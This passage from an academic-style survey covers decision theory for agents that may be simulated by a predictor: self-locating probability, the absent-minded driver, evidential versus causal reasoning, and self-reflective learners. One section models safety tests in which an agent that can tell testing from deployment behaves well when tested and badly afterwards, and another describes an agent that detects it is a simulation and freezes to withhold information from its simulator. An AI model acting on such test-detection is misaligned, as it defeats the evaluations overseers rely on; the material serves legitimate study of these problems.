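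- **The self-indication assumption**, also called thirding, weights each situation by the expected number of calls of the agent it contains.
- **Halfing** keeps the original probability that the predictor runs a simulation, and divides it evenly between the calls in such a round.

Thirders and halfers can disagree about what to do. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent in 60 per cent of rounds, which makes it right 80 per cent of the time. Each round has one real call and on average 0.6 simulated calls, so a thirder thinks it is the copy with probability $0.6/1.6 = 0.375$. It calculates that one-boxing is better by $0.375 \times 10 - 0.625 \times 5 = 0.625$. A halfer puts the probability at 0.3 and calculates that one-boxing is worse by 0.5. Always one-boxing earns 8 per round on average and always two-boxing earns 7, so the halfer earns 1 less per round than the thirder.

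The thirder starts to one-box when the predictor's accuracy rises above 0.75, exactly the point at which one-boxing becomes the best policy. The halfer starts only when the accuracy is above 5/6.

Conitzer explains the difference in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017). He considers games in which the agent chooses on separate occasions and the payoffs add up, as they do here. A thirder weights each occasion in proportion to the probability that it occurs, which is also its weight in the expected total. A halfer divides that weight by the number of occasions in the same round, and so underweights rounds with many occasions.

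### The absent-minded driver

Game theorists had encountered this problem when studying imperfect recall, where a decision-maker forgets something it once knew. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he won't remember whether he has passed one.

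A rule of always exiting earns 0 and a rule of always continuing earns 1. He can do better by randomising. If he continues with probability $p$ at each intersection, he gets home with probability $p(1-p)$ and reaches the motel with probability $p^2$, so the value is

$$V(p) = 4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

This is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3.

Now suppose he has adopted this rule and comes to an intersection. He reaches the first one on every trip and the second on two trips in three. Under the self-indication assumption, the probability that he is at the first is $1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5$. Whether he should keep to the rule depends on what he thinks he is deciding.

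If he is choosing only what to do at this intersection, and expects to follow the plan at any other, the options are equally good:

- Exiting earns 4 if he is at the second intersection, so it is worth $\tfrac25 \times 4 = \tfrac85$.
- Continuing from the first intersection is worth $\tfrac13 \times 4 + \tfrac23 \times 1 = 2$, and from the second it is worth 1, so on average it is worth $\tfrac35 \times 2 + \tfrac25 \times 1 = \tfrac85$.

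He therefore has no reason to abandon the plan. If he used halfing instead, he would assign probability 2/3 to being at the first intersection. His expected payoff would then be 5/3 for continuing and 4/3 for exiting, so he would abandon the best plan and always continue.

If the driver thinks he is choosing a new rule for this intersection and any later one, he wants to change the plan even when he assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first intersection. Continuing with probability 1/3 now looks best. The only rule he would not want to change in this way is to exit with probability 5/9, which earns about 1.19 on average, compared with 1.33 for the original plan.

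Aumann, Hart and Perry replied that the driver can choose his action only at the intersection where he is. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein call this plausible but not compelling. They ask why a driver who departs from his plan here should expect to follow it at an intersection that looks exactly the same. The same question arises for an agent that may be simulated, because the calculation of 2.5 in favour of one-boxing varies the choice in one call and holds the other fixed, although both calls run the same program on the same input. The next section considers agents that treat their choice as evidence about the other call.

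### Taylor's theorem

Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) states the general result. UDT is updateless decision theory, which here means following the policy with the highest expected utility from the start. SIA is the self-indication assumption. An environment is memoryless if the agent must choose using only its current observation. The driver's problem is memoryless, and so is Newcomb's problem if the predictor runs a copy of the agent.

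The proof considers a small change to the policy. Suppose that after some observation the agent takes action $b$ slightly less often and action $a$ slightly more often. The value of the policy then changes at the rate

$$\sum_s N(s)\,\big[Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)\big],$$

where the sum runs over the situations $s$ that produce this observation. $N(s)$ is the expected number of times the agent is in situation $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected final payoff if it takes $a$ this once and follows its policy in every other call.

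A causal reasoner who uses the self-indication assumption compares $a$ and $b$ by the same sum, divided by the total number of calls. So if the reasoner prefers $a$ but the policy sometimes takes $b$, shifting some probability from $b$ to $a$ raises the policy's value, which means the policy wasn't optimal. Every optimal policy therefore passes the causal reasoner's test. For the driver, $N$ is 1 at the first intersection and 2/3 at the second. Continuing instead of exiting gains 2 at the first and loses 3 at the second, so the sum is $1 \cdot 2 - (2/3) \cdot 3 = 0$. Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved the corresponding result for decision problems with imperfect recall.

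The theorem also covers Nesov's puzzle if Omega simulates you to find out whether you would pay. When Omega asks you for 100 dollars, you may be the real person after tails or the simulated one after heads. The two cases are equally likely. Paying costs 100 dollars in the first and brings the real person 10,000 dollars in the second, so the average gain is 4,950 dollars, the same as the value of the policy before the toss. Because you may be the simulated person, you can't assume that the coin landed tails, as Nesov's readers did when they objected that paying can't bring you anything once the coin has landed.

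### Bad policies that also pass

The converse of the theorem fails, because the test only detects improvements from changing one call at a time. Suppose the predictor runs three independent copies of the agent and fills the opaque box if at least two of them one-box. The value of the policy is then

$$V(p) = 10(3p^2 - 2p^3) + 5(1-p).$$

An agent in this problem thinks it is one of the copies with probability 3/4. But its choice as a copy matters only if the other two copies disagree, which happens with probability $2p(1-p)$. One-boxing is therefore better by

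$$\tfrac34 \times 10 \times 2p(1-p) - \tfrac14 \times 5 = 15p(1-p) - 1.25.$$

| Probability of one-boxing | Advantage of one-boxing | Passes the test? | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.25 | yes | 5 |
| 0.09 | 0 | yes | 4.78 |
| 0.91 | 0 | yes | 10.22 |
| 1 | −1.25 | no | 10 |

An agent that expects to two-box in every call has no reason to do otherwise, since a single one-boxing copy would be outvoted. An agent following the policy with $p = 0.09$ also has no reason to change, although that policy is the worst of all. The best policy one-boxes about 91 per cent of the time. It beats always one-boxing because the majority of the copies will still nearly always one-box, and the real agent sometimes gets the transparent box as well. *When to take one box, when to take two* similarly finds that randomising may be best if the predictor runs several somewhat unreliable simulations.

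A causal reasoner therefore needs some further way to choose among the policies that pass, while an updateless agent takes the best one. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) shows that the policies that pass are exactly those that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a maximum. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) shows that at least one such policy always exists, even in games with several players. Gradient methods can find an approximate one efficiently, but finding the best policy is NP-hard.

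Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, tested gradient methods on 61 problems. In the problems they report in detail, these methods found the best policy whenever an exact solver finished and identified it. They also constructed a problem in which the methods end up at a policy that is arbitrarily bad compared with the best one.

### If the predictor doesn't run a copy

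A predictor may need much less than a full simulation. A commenter on Aaronson's post pointed out that it has to forecast only which box you take, which might depend on a small part of your brain. Aaronson replied that you could base the choice on anything you know. For example, you could think of a childhood quarrel about candy bars, count the letters in the names involved, and one-box if the total is odd. A predictor that is always right would have to be able to predict that choice too.

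This reply is weaker for people who don't choose that way. The same commenter later added that if Aaronson's argument became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether you knew and accepted it.

In *When to take one box, when to take two*, the recommendation depends on how the predictor works. If it relies on categories, such as whether you study philosophy, there is no simulated copy that you might be, and the paper recommends two-boxing. The paper argues that a predictor could reach an accuracy like 99.99 per cent only by simulating your thoughts in detail, and in that case it recommends one-boxing. The one-boxing recommendation assumes that the simulation would be conscious. If it weren't, you would know that you were not the simulation, and the paper would recommend two-boxing.

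If the agent is a computer program, the predictor can run an exact copy of it, as Alexander and colleagues' software does. The paper leaves open whether the right choice for an artificial agent is the same as for a human, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs would be one conscious being or two. Taylor's theorem doesn't depend on the answer, since it uses only the number of times the environment calls the policy.

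Cooper and colleagues try to extend the argument to predictors that run no copies. In one of their examples, a woman in a prisoner's dilemma believes that if she cooperates with probability $p$, her twin sister cooperates with probability

$$\tfrac16 + 2p^2 - \tfrac43 p^3.$$

The formula is the same as if the twin ran three copies of her sister and followed the majority with probability 5/6. The sister can therefore reason as though she might be one of those copies, even though neither sister simulates the other.

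An exact translation isn't always possible. Cooper and colleagues prove that if the environment's response to the agent's policy is continuous, simulations can approximate it as closely as we like. If the response is also differentiable, the agent can assign a probability to being each part of the environment that responds to its policy, with higher probabilities for parts that respond more strongly. Every optimal policy then passes the causal reasoner's test.

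These beliefs don't help an agent find the best policy, because it can work them out only if it knows how the environment responds. Many different sets of weights also give the same result. Cooper and colleagues say they aim to justify good policies to a causal reasoner, but someone who doubts that a predictor without copies contains anything like the agent may reject the justification. They also construct a problem with a discontinuous response in which the best policy fails the test under every reasonable assignment of such beliefs.

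### If the agent and the copy see different things

Suppose the simulated boxes have a visible flaw, and the agent one-boxes when it sees the flaw and two-boxes otherwise. The copy one-boxes, so the opaque box is full when the real agent takes both boxes and earns 15. This is the best policy in that environment, and the agent can follow it without working out whether it is the copy.

Tewolde and colleagues study this difficulty in safety tests, where a tester simulates an agent and deploys it only if it behaves well. They mention Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests. In one example, a deployed agent gets a reward of 10 for behaving badly and 1 for behaving well. The tester runs a first simulation with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second with the same probability. An agent that fails a simulation gets nothing.

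If the agent can't tell a test from deployment, always behaving badly earns 2 and always behaving well earns 1. The best policy is to behave well about 55 per cent of the time, which earns about 2.4. If the agent can tell them apart, it behaves well in tests and badly afterwards, and earns 10.

A simulation has to include the agent's surroundings as well as the agent. In Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, a reader asked what the simulated person finds on opening the box. Another reader suggested that the predictor could stop the simulation at that point, since it already has its answer. The agent cannot base its choice on a difference between the simulation and reality that appears only after it has chosen.

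The agent and its copy may also see different things without this affecting the prediction. Cooper and colleagues imagine twins in a prisoner's dilemma who reason alike but wear shoes of different colours. A causal reasoner who looks at her shoes knows which twin she is and defects, although both would do better with a policy of cooperating. Cooper and colleagues propose letting an agent give some probability to being anything whose behaviour depends on its policy, even if that thing has different observations. This is a demanding requirement, because each twin must give some probability to being the other even though she can see the colour of her own shoes.

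### Whose reward does the copy care about?

The argument for one-boxing assumes that the copy wants the real agent to be rich. Aaronson states this assumption in a reply to a reader. If the copy and the real agent each cared only about the money in their own call, two-boxing would be better in both calls, because the copy would gain 5 simulated units and the real agent would gain 5 real ones.

The formal results assume that a simulated copy values outcomes for the real agent. Taylor assigns utility to the final state of the whole process, and Piccione and Rubinstein's driver has one payoff for the whole trip. The value $V(\pi)$ of a policy in a Newcomblike decision process includes only real rewards, so an agent that maximises it has to value what its copies do for the real agent.

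Ordinary value learners don't meet this condition, because they estimate an action's value from the rewards that follow it in their own run. When a simulated copy one-boxes, the real agent receives the resulting 10 and credits it to whichever action it took itself. If the copy's choice and the real one are independent draws from the same policy, two-boxing still averages 5 more than one-boxing. A learner can't get the simulation argument from those averages. It would need a model of the environment in which the predictor calls the learner's own policy.

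## Should the agent treat its own action as evidence of what was predicted?

Copies of the same program tend to make similar choices. An agent that one-boxes therefore gets evidence that the predictor's copy did too, even though its choice can't affect the copy. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) uses this evidence and chooses the act that would give it reason to expect the best outcome.

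Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, describe the disagreement with CDT in terms of a hidden state $s$, which may influence both the agent's action and its reward. EDT values an action $a$ at

$$\sum_s P(s \mid a)\, u(s, a),$$

while CDT uses $P(s)$ in place of $P(s \mid a)$, because the action doesn't cause the hidden state. In Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is whether the opaque box is full. With 10 or nothing in that box and 5 in the transparent one, EDT recommends one-boxing only if a full box is more likely given one-boxing than given two-boxing, by more than one half. If the predictor foresees the action itself with 90 per cent accuracy, the difference is 0.8, and one-boxing wins by 9 to 6. For CDT the difference is always zero, so two-boxing wins by 5.

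### An agent that is unsure of its own policy

Bell and colleagues' predictor reads only the policy's probability of one-boxing, $p$, and fills the box with that probability. The action can still be evidence if the agent doesn't know its own $p$, because one-boxing suggests that $p$ is high. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{full} \mid \text{one-box}) = \frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]}, \qquad P(\text{full} \mid \text{two-box}) = \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{1 - E[p]}.$$

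| What the agent believes about $p$ | Chance of a full box if it one-boxes | Chance if it two-boxes | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any value from 0 to 1, equally likely | 2/3 | 1/3 | 6.67 | 8.33 |
| Very near 0 or very near 1, equally likely | about 1 | about 0 | about 10 | about 5 |
| Exactly 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5 | 10 |

The difference between the two chances equals the variance of $p$ divided by $E[p](1 - E[p])$. It is zero for an agent that knows its mixture exactly, and close to 1 for an agent that knows it nearly always makes the same choice but not which one. The agent in the first row has a difference of 1/3, less than the 1/2 it needs to one-box. With Nozick's payoffs of a million and a thousand dollars, a difference of 0.001 is enough, so the same agent one-boxes and expects 666,667 dollars, compared with 334,333 from two-boxing.

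A learner that observes its own choices becomes less uncertain about $p$. If it starts from the first row and treats its choices as independent draws from a fixed $p$, the difference after $n$ observations is $1/(n+3)$, whatever the choices were. Even with Nozick's payoffs, two-boxing looks better after 998 observations. An evidential learner with exact knowledge of its own policy agrees with CDT. If it acts on that, it ends up always two-boxing, which is the only ratifiable policy.

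Partial self-knowledge can also make an agent alternate between one-boxing and two-boxing. Suppose the agent thinks that its $p$ is either 0.99 or 0.01, with equal probability. In the first round it one-boxes, because it expects 9.80 from one-boxing and 5.20 from two-boxing. It is then 99 per cent sure that its $p$ is 0.99. Two-boxing in the second round would make the two values equally likely again, so the agent would expect the box to be full half the time and its reward to be 10.00. It expects only 9.90 from one-boxing, so it two-boxes. This restores its original uncertainty, and it one-boxes again in the third round. A predictor that reads the actual rule for each round fills the box every other time, and the agent averages 7.5. The agent wrongly models itself as a biased coin when it is following a rule. Embedded Bayesian agents, covered in a later section, have to learn a model of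 themselves from the same kind of history.

An agent that gives two-boxing a probability of zero can't calculate what two-boxing would indicate. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), EDT doesn't consider actions with zero probability, so an agent that is certain of either choice keeps making it. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent's model to give every action a positive probability.

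*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) gives a general reason why an agent's self-knowledge stops its action from being evidence of what was predicted. An action can be evidence about something it doesn't cause only if the two share a cause. Once we condition on all the direct causes of the action, ordinary conditional probabilities equal causal effects. The paper argues that an agent learning from its own experience is aware of those causes.

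This reasonably describes a program that knows its policy and draws fresh random numbers, but not a learner that averages its rewards without recording which policy it was following. The ε-greedy learner discussed earlier averaged its rewards this way, so one-boxing was associated with a full box in its averages.

Standard versions of Newcomb's problem rule out this kind of self-knowledge. *When to take one box, when to take two* states explicitly that nothing the participants know about themselves may change how likely they think the prediction is to be correct, given their act. An agent that knows $p = 0.9$ violates this condition, because the forecast is right 90 per cent of the time when the agent one-boxes and 10 per cent when it two-boxes.

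### Evidence over several steps

Everitt and colleagues extend both theories to an agent that acts repeatedly. Their agent has a model $\mu$ of the hidden state, the percepts (what it observes, including rewards) and its own actions. After a history $h$, the value of a plan whose next action is $a$ is

$$V(h) = \sum_e P(e)\,\big[u(e) + V(h a e)\big],$$

where $e$ is the next percept. There are three versions, which differ in how they calculate $P(e)$:

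- **Action-evidential:** $\mu(e \mid h, a)$. Only the next action counts as new evidence.
- **Policy-evidential:** $\mu(e \mid h, a, \text{the rest of the plan})$. The actions the agent plans to take later count as well.
- **Causal:** $\mu(e \mid h, \text{do}(a))$. The notation $\text{do}(a)$ means that the agent treats the action as set from outside, so it carries no information about its causes.

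In all three versions, past actions are evidence about the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues prove that there is no separate policy-causal version, because actions set from outside provide no evidence about earlier percepts.

The differences matter if the agent can look into the opaque box before choosing. Suppose the predictor is 99 per cent accurate and the agent initially assigns a probability of one half to the box being full.

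| Plan | Action-evidential value | Policy-evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't look, one-box | 9.9 | 9.9 | 5 |
| Don't look, two-box | 5.1 | 5.1 | 10 |
| Look, one-box | 5 | 9.9 | 5 |
| Look, two-box | 10 | 5.1 | 10 |

Everitt and colleagues allow only plans that the agent would carry out. Every version of the agent two-boxes once it has seen the contents, so looking and then one-boxing isn't available. The policy-evidential agent therefore refuses to look. The action-evidential agent looks, because looking alone isn't evidence about the box, and it expects to find 10 there half the time. It ignores that its later two-boxing is evidence of an empty box, and it actually earns about 5.1. With Everitt and colleagues' dollar amounts, both evidential agents refuse to look. Both value not looking and then one-boxing at 990,000. The action-evidential agent values looking and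 then two-boxing at 501,000, and the policy-evidential agent values it at 11,000.

Everitt and colleagues separate the two evidential versions with another example. A parasite makes people more likely to pet kittens, and half the population has it. Illness lowers the agent's utility by 10. A doctor can prevent it, but seeing the doctor lowers utility by 4. The agent decides whether to see the doctor before it knows whether it will meet a kitten. The action-evidential agent values skipping the doctor and not petting any kitten at −4.3, so it sees the doctor. The policy-evidential agent values the same plan at −3.5 because it counts its plan not to pet as evidence that it is healthy, so it skips the doctor.

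That verdict depends on an incidental detail of the calculation. An infected agent that meets no kitten still takes a second action, which has no effect. The plan specifies one of two equally likely options for that action, so conditioning on the plan halves the weight of this bad outcome. Without this second action, the same formula would give −5.1 and the policy-evidential agent would see the doctor too. Conditioning on a plan in this way is different from learning what kind of agent one is.

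### One distribution for actions and percepts

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealised, uncomputable agent that plans optimally over a mixture of all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. It predicts percepts from actions but doesn't predict the actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant, joint AIXI, that predicts the whole sequence of actions and percepts with a single universal distribution $\xi$. When it considers action $a$ after history $h$, a hypothesis $\nu_i$ with prior weight $w_i$ has weight

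$$\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h a)}{\xi(h a)}.$$

The numerator includes the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the agent's actions. Considering one-boxing therefore shifts weight towards hypotheses under which the agent one-boxes. If the box also tends to be full under those hypotheses, one-boxing is evidence that the box is full. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of action-evidential decision theory. Joint AIXI doesn't condition on the actions it plans to take later, so it has the same limitation as the agent that looks into the box.

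Under this weighting, a hypothesis with the right rule for percepts can lose weight because it predicts the actions badly. Wyeth and Hutter show that this can be a serious problem even in a trivial environment, where each percept is 0 or 1 and repeats the agent's last action. They prove that for some sequence of actions, the joint distribution never permanently assigns high probability to the next percept matching the action. The probability it gives to the whole record of percepts tends to zero. The ordinary AIXI mixture can't fail this way, because it gives the copying environment a fixed positive weight that no sequence of actions can reduce.

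The proof assumes that an adversary chooses the actions, and the sequence has to be uncomputable. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would ever produce such a sequence.

They also show that rescaling the universal mixture's probabilities prevents the failure. Some programs in the mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to less than 1. If we divide each by their sum, the predictions converge to the correct percepts in every deterministic environment that AIXI considers, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter think this probably doesn't extend to random environments, but the question is open. The result therefore doesn't cover a predictor that fills the box by sampling from the agent's policy. Also, no hypothesis in the mixture can compute joint AIXI's own policy exactly. Reflective AIXI, described in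 a later section, removes this mismatch.

### Machines that respond to an inclination

Sometimes an agent has evidence about the hidden state before it acts, in the form of an inclination. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a casino that has two slot machines, one of which is blinking. Sober gamblers tend to choose the quiet machine and drunk gamblers the blinking one, without being aware of why. The machines have cameras and can tell who is drunk, so the owners set the odds against whatever each gambler is inclined to do:

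| Gambler | Chance of winning on the machine he is inclined to play | Chance on the other machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sober | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk | 20% | 40% |

Half the gamblers are drunk, so those who follow their inclination win 15 per cent of the time. State inspectors who assign gamblers to machines at random measure a 30 per cent win rate on each machine, exactly the legal minimum. Standard bandit algorithms compare the two machines' averages, find no difference, and do no better than choosing at random. A gambler who notices which machine he is about to play and switches to the other wins 45 per cent of the time.

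Bareinboim and colleagues therefore propose estimating each action's value separately for each intended action. They prove that the best policy of this kind is never worse than the best policy that ignores intentions. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the casino first appeared in a 2015 paper by Bareinboim and others, where a standard algorithm that ignored the gambler's intention kept losing at a constant rate.

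The inclination is useful only because the gambler can't observe what causes it. In Schulte and Poupart's view, a program with access to all the causes of its own choices would gain nothing from using its inclination. The method also works only if the machines keep responding to the first inclination. A predictor that reads the whole policy would also read the rule "do the opposite of what I'm inclined to do", and could set the odds against it.

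### When an overseer assigns the score

In reinforcement learning, the agent maximises a reward that something else calculates. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) asks whether the agent's choice follows its own decision theory or that of the overseer who scores it, and finds that the answer depends on what the overseer sees.

Suppose the predictor predicts the agent's action with 90 per cent accuracy. If the overseer sees how much money the agent made, the score is that amount. An evidential agent then one-boxes and a causal agent two-boxes, whichever theory the overseer holds.

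If the overseer sees only the action, she has to estimate the payoff. An evidential overseer gives a score of 9 for one-boxing and 6 for two-boxing. A causal overseer who thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty gives 5 and 10. The action alone determines the expected score, so both kinds of agent choose the action that is best under the overseer's theory.

After seeing the agent two-box, a causal overseer agrees that it probably made about 6. But if she reports that estimate, she rewards one-boxing, which she considers a mistake. To get the behaviour she wants, she has to give scores she knows are inaccurate.

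Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the overseer's theory to guide the agent's choices should have her assign scores before she observes the results, although the less accurate scores may slow learning. His proofs concern a single decision by an agent that already has a model of the world, and he leaves open which theory describes existing learning algorithms.

### Does it pay to follow EDT?

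EDT's defenders often argue that one-boxers end up richer. Sjölander makes this claim precise by asking what would happen if a policy-maker could make everyone follow a given theory. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which switching people from EDT to CDT raises the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing. If EDT agents one-box and CDT agents two-box, CDT does better whenever $\Delta$ is smaller than the ratio of the small prize to the large one. That ratio is 0.5 with the payoffs used here.

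An EDT agent also one-boxes only if a difference in probabilities exceeds 0.5, but that difference measures correlation, while $\Delta$ measures a causal effect. A predictor that uses age and education may be accurate even though its predictions don't depend on anyone's decision theory. In that case $\Delta$ is zero, and people who adopt EDT give up the 5 in the transparent box. *When to take one box, when to take two* likewise advises taking both boxes when the predictor relies on statistical patterns. If the predictor reads the policy, $\Delta$ can be as high as 1.

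Weatherson doubts that comparing decision theories by their earnings settles much, because for almost any two theories there is a problem in which one earns more than the other. His *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024) describes a case with several decisions in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT.

XOR blackmail, or the *termite dilemma*, is a simpler case against EDT. An honest and highly accurate predictor sends the owner of a building a letter saying that exactly one of two things is true: the owner will pay the predictor $1,000, or the building already has termites, which will cost $1,000,000. Given the letter, paying means that there are no termites and refusing means that there are. EDT therefore recommends paying, although the payment has no effect on whether the building has termites. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes an earlier version, in which a researcher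 extracts money from a stock-trading program that stands to lose money from a scandal.

Suppose one building in 100 has termites. Owners who would refuse lose 10,000 dollars on average. Owners who would pay have termites just as often, but they get the letter and pay whenever they have none, so they lose 10,990 dollars on average.

A defender of EDT can point out that among owners who receive the letter, those who pay are far better off, but this is only because a willingness to pay changes who receives it. A better reply is to apply EDT to whole policies before the letter arrives. Refusing is then the better policy, since neither policy is evidence about termites. This reply doesn't work for the sequential versions of Everitt and colleagues, because they require the agent to choose the best action again after each percept. Once the letter has arrived, an agent following either evidential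 version pays.

*Functional Decision Theory* argues that self-knowledge doesn't help either, unless the owner is certain not to pay. This is true if the predictor foresees the action itself. If the predictor samples its forecast from the owner's policy, an owner who knows that policy learns nothing about termites from paying, so EDT tells her to refuse. An owner who considers every probability of her paying equally likely still pays under EDT, because for her the chance of termites is 0.5 per cent if she pays and 2 per cent if she refuses, a difference worth about 14,800 dollars. So with this kind of predictor, self-knowledge removes both EDT's advantage in Newcomb's problem and its loss here.

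*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) gives a counterexample that needs no predictor. Kidnappers toss a coin and will torture John if it lands tails. He sees a light in each of two rounds. The light is red with probability 90 per cent if the coin landed tails and 10 per cent if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay a dollar to make any later light red regardless of the coin. He forgets each round once it ends, and he is sure that he always decides the same way.

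If John doesn't pay, a red light means a 90 per cent chance of torture. If he does, he may have rigged the red light he sees, so it is weaker evidence. Under the self-indication assumption from the previous section, the chance falls to about 87 per cent. Under EDT, he should pay if he cares enough about avoiding torture, even though paying only makes the light less informative.

The argument depends on how John should reason about which round he is in. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that on one rival view, he learns from seeing red only that a red light appears at least once. On that view, the chance of torture is about 84 per cent whether or not he pays, so EDT gives him no reason to pay. They also acknowledge that requiring decisions to be ratifiable would plausibly change what EDT recommends, but they are sceptical of this requirement because it sometimes rules out every option.

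## Does good performance require the agent to model itself?

An agent's knowledge of its own policy can change which choice evidential decision theory recommends. Alexander and colleagues argue more broadly that an agent must be self-reflective to do well on average across extended environments, meaning that it must choose its actions partly by considering what it would do in other situations.

An extended environment is like a game whose rules depend on the contents of a box. Players may look inside without penalty, and those who do have an advantage. In an extended environment the rules depend on the agent's own policy, so an agent that examines its policy should have a similar advantage. Rewards that depend on an agent's hypothetical behaviour would often seem random to an agent that doesn't examine its policy.

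### Measuring self-reflection

Alexander and colleagues define "on average" by adapting a measure of machine intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The measure is a weighted sum of an agent's expected total reward over all computable environments. The environments can't all have equal weight because there are infinitely many of them, and simpler ones count for more.

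Simple here means low in Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long random string usually has no short program. An environment's complexity is the Kolmogorov complexity of a program for it. Each environment has weight $2^{-K}$, so one that takes 20 bits to specify counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 30.

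Alexander and colleagues take the same sum over extended environments:

$$\Upsilon_{ext}(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi,$$

where $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward of agent $\pi$ in environment $\mu$. The sum covers every computable extended environment in which all computable agents have total rewards between −1 and 1. The environment receives the agent as a program, but it has to respond in the same way to any two programs that compute the same policy.

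Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no algorithm computes $K$. A high score also doesn't have to come from self-reflection. The sum includes ordinary environments, which are extended environments that ignore the policy, so ordinary skill raises the score too. The contribution from ordinary environments cancels out only when we compare two agents that behave identically in all of them.

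### Three environments

Three of the paper's examples give the agent a reward of +1 whenever it acts as a hypothetical version of itself would, and −1 whenever it doesn't. Strictly, the rewards would have to be discounted for these examples to qualify for the sum, since otherwise the total reward has no limit.

IgnoreRewards, described in the first section, rewards the agent for acting as it would have if every reward so far had been zero. Alexander and colleagues call this seemingly paradoxical. An agent that works out the rule and starts to ignore its rewards does so because of those rewards.

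ReverseHistory rewards the agent for acting as it would have if its history had happened in reverse order. Alexander and colleagues imagine an experimenter who rewards a person for speaking backwards. The person might learn to imitate backward speech, but would still act as if time were moving forward. An experimenter with a perfect simulation of the person could instead reward the person for doing whatever they would do if time really ran backwards. Humans may be unable to do well at this.

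The third environment compares the agent with a copy that has half its learning rate. Suppose both start with a value estimate of 0 for going left and 0.3 for going right, and an exploratory move to the left brings a reward of 1. An agent with a learning rate of 0.5 raises its estimate for left to 0.5 and prefers left. The copy raises its estimate only to 0.25 and still prefers right. To earn the reward, the agent has to go right, even though its estimates favor left. This environment doesn't quite fit the formal measure, because two programs can compute the same policy with different learning rates.

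The learning-rate environment takes as little compute to run as IgnoreRewards, because one copy is enough for the whole run. ReverseHistory needs a newly trained copy every turn, because it adds new turns to the beginning of the copy's history. In the first version of the paper, from October 2021, Alexander and colleagues report that they had feared many environments would have this problem, but 23 of their 25 did not. The exceptions were ReverseHistory and an environment based on déjà vu, which inserts new turns into the middle of the copy's history.

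### The Reality Check

Alexander and colleagues also propose a way to modify existing agents so that they do better in environments like these. The modified agent, $\pi_{RC}$, is the Reality Check of the original agent $\pi$:

$$\pi_{RC}(x_1 y_1 \ldots x_n) = \begin{cases} \pi(x_1 y_1 \ldots x_n) & \text{if } \pi \text{ would have taken every action in the history} \\ \pi(x_1) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

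When given an impossible history, the agent freezes, repeating the action it would have taken on the first turn. The 2021 version describes such an agent as concluding that it must be a simulation and freezing to avoid giving information to whoever is simulating it. The simulated copy in Newcomb's problem can't draw this conclusion, because it sees exactly what the real agent sees.

The check is easy to program. Each time the agent trains on a turn, it compares the recorded action with the action it would have chosen, and it freezes permanently at the first mismatch.

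The main theorem is that the Reality Check makes no difference in ordinary environments, where the modified agent takes the same actions and gets the same rewards as the original. The history of actual play contains only actions that the agent chose, so it always passes the check. The agent can freeze only inside a simulation. In an extended environment, freezing can change the rewards because the environment may respond to what the frozen copy does.

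IgnoreRewards illustrates how this helps:

1. The environment trains its copy on the agent's real actions, with every reward set to zero.
2. The real agent learns from its rewards, so sooner or later it takes an action that the copy would not have taken.
3. The copy finds this action in its history and freezes on its first action.
4. From then on, the environment pays +1 for that one action and −1 for any other, which an ordinary learner quickly discovers.

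In the learning-rate environment, the copy freezes once the real agent takes an action that a slower learner would not have taken. In ReverseHistory, a frozen copy responds only to the first item in the reversed history, which is the latest observation and reward. Before training, most learners make a first choice that doesn't depend on the reward, so here too the copy repeats one action.

### Tests with CartPole and other environments

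Alexander and colleagues considered these environments too simple for a practical benchmark, so they combined two of them with CartPole, a standard control task. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it, and earns a reward of 1 for each step that the pole stays up. The combined version is like playing with two joysticks of different colours that move the cart in the same way. If the agent uses a different joystick from the one its hypothetical version would have used, its reward for that step is −1.

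DQN and PPO each ran for 10,000 episodes with and without the Reality Check, once under the IgnoreRewards rule and once under the learning-rate rule. The whole experiment was repeated with 10 random seeds. The Reality Check significantly improved both algorithms under both rules. The paper presents the results as learning curves and gives no table of scores.

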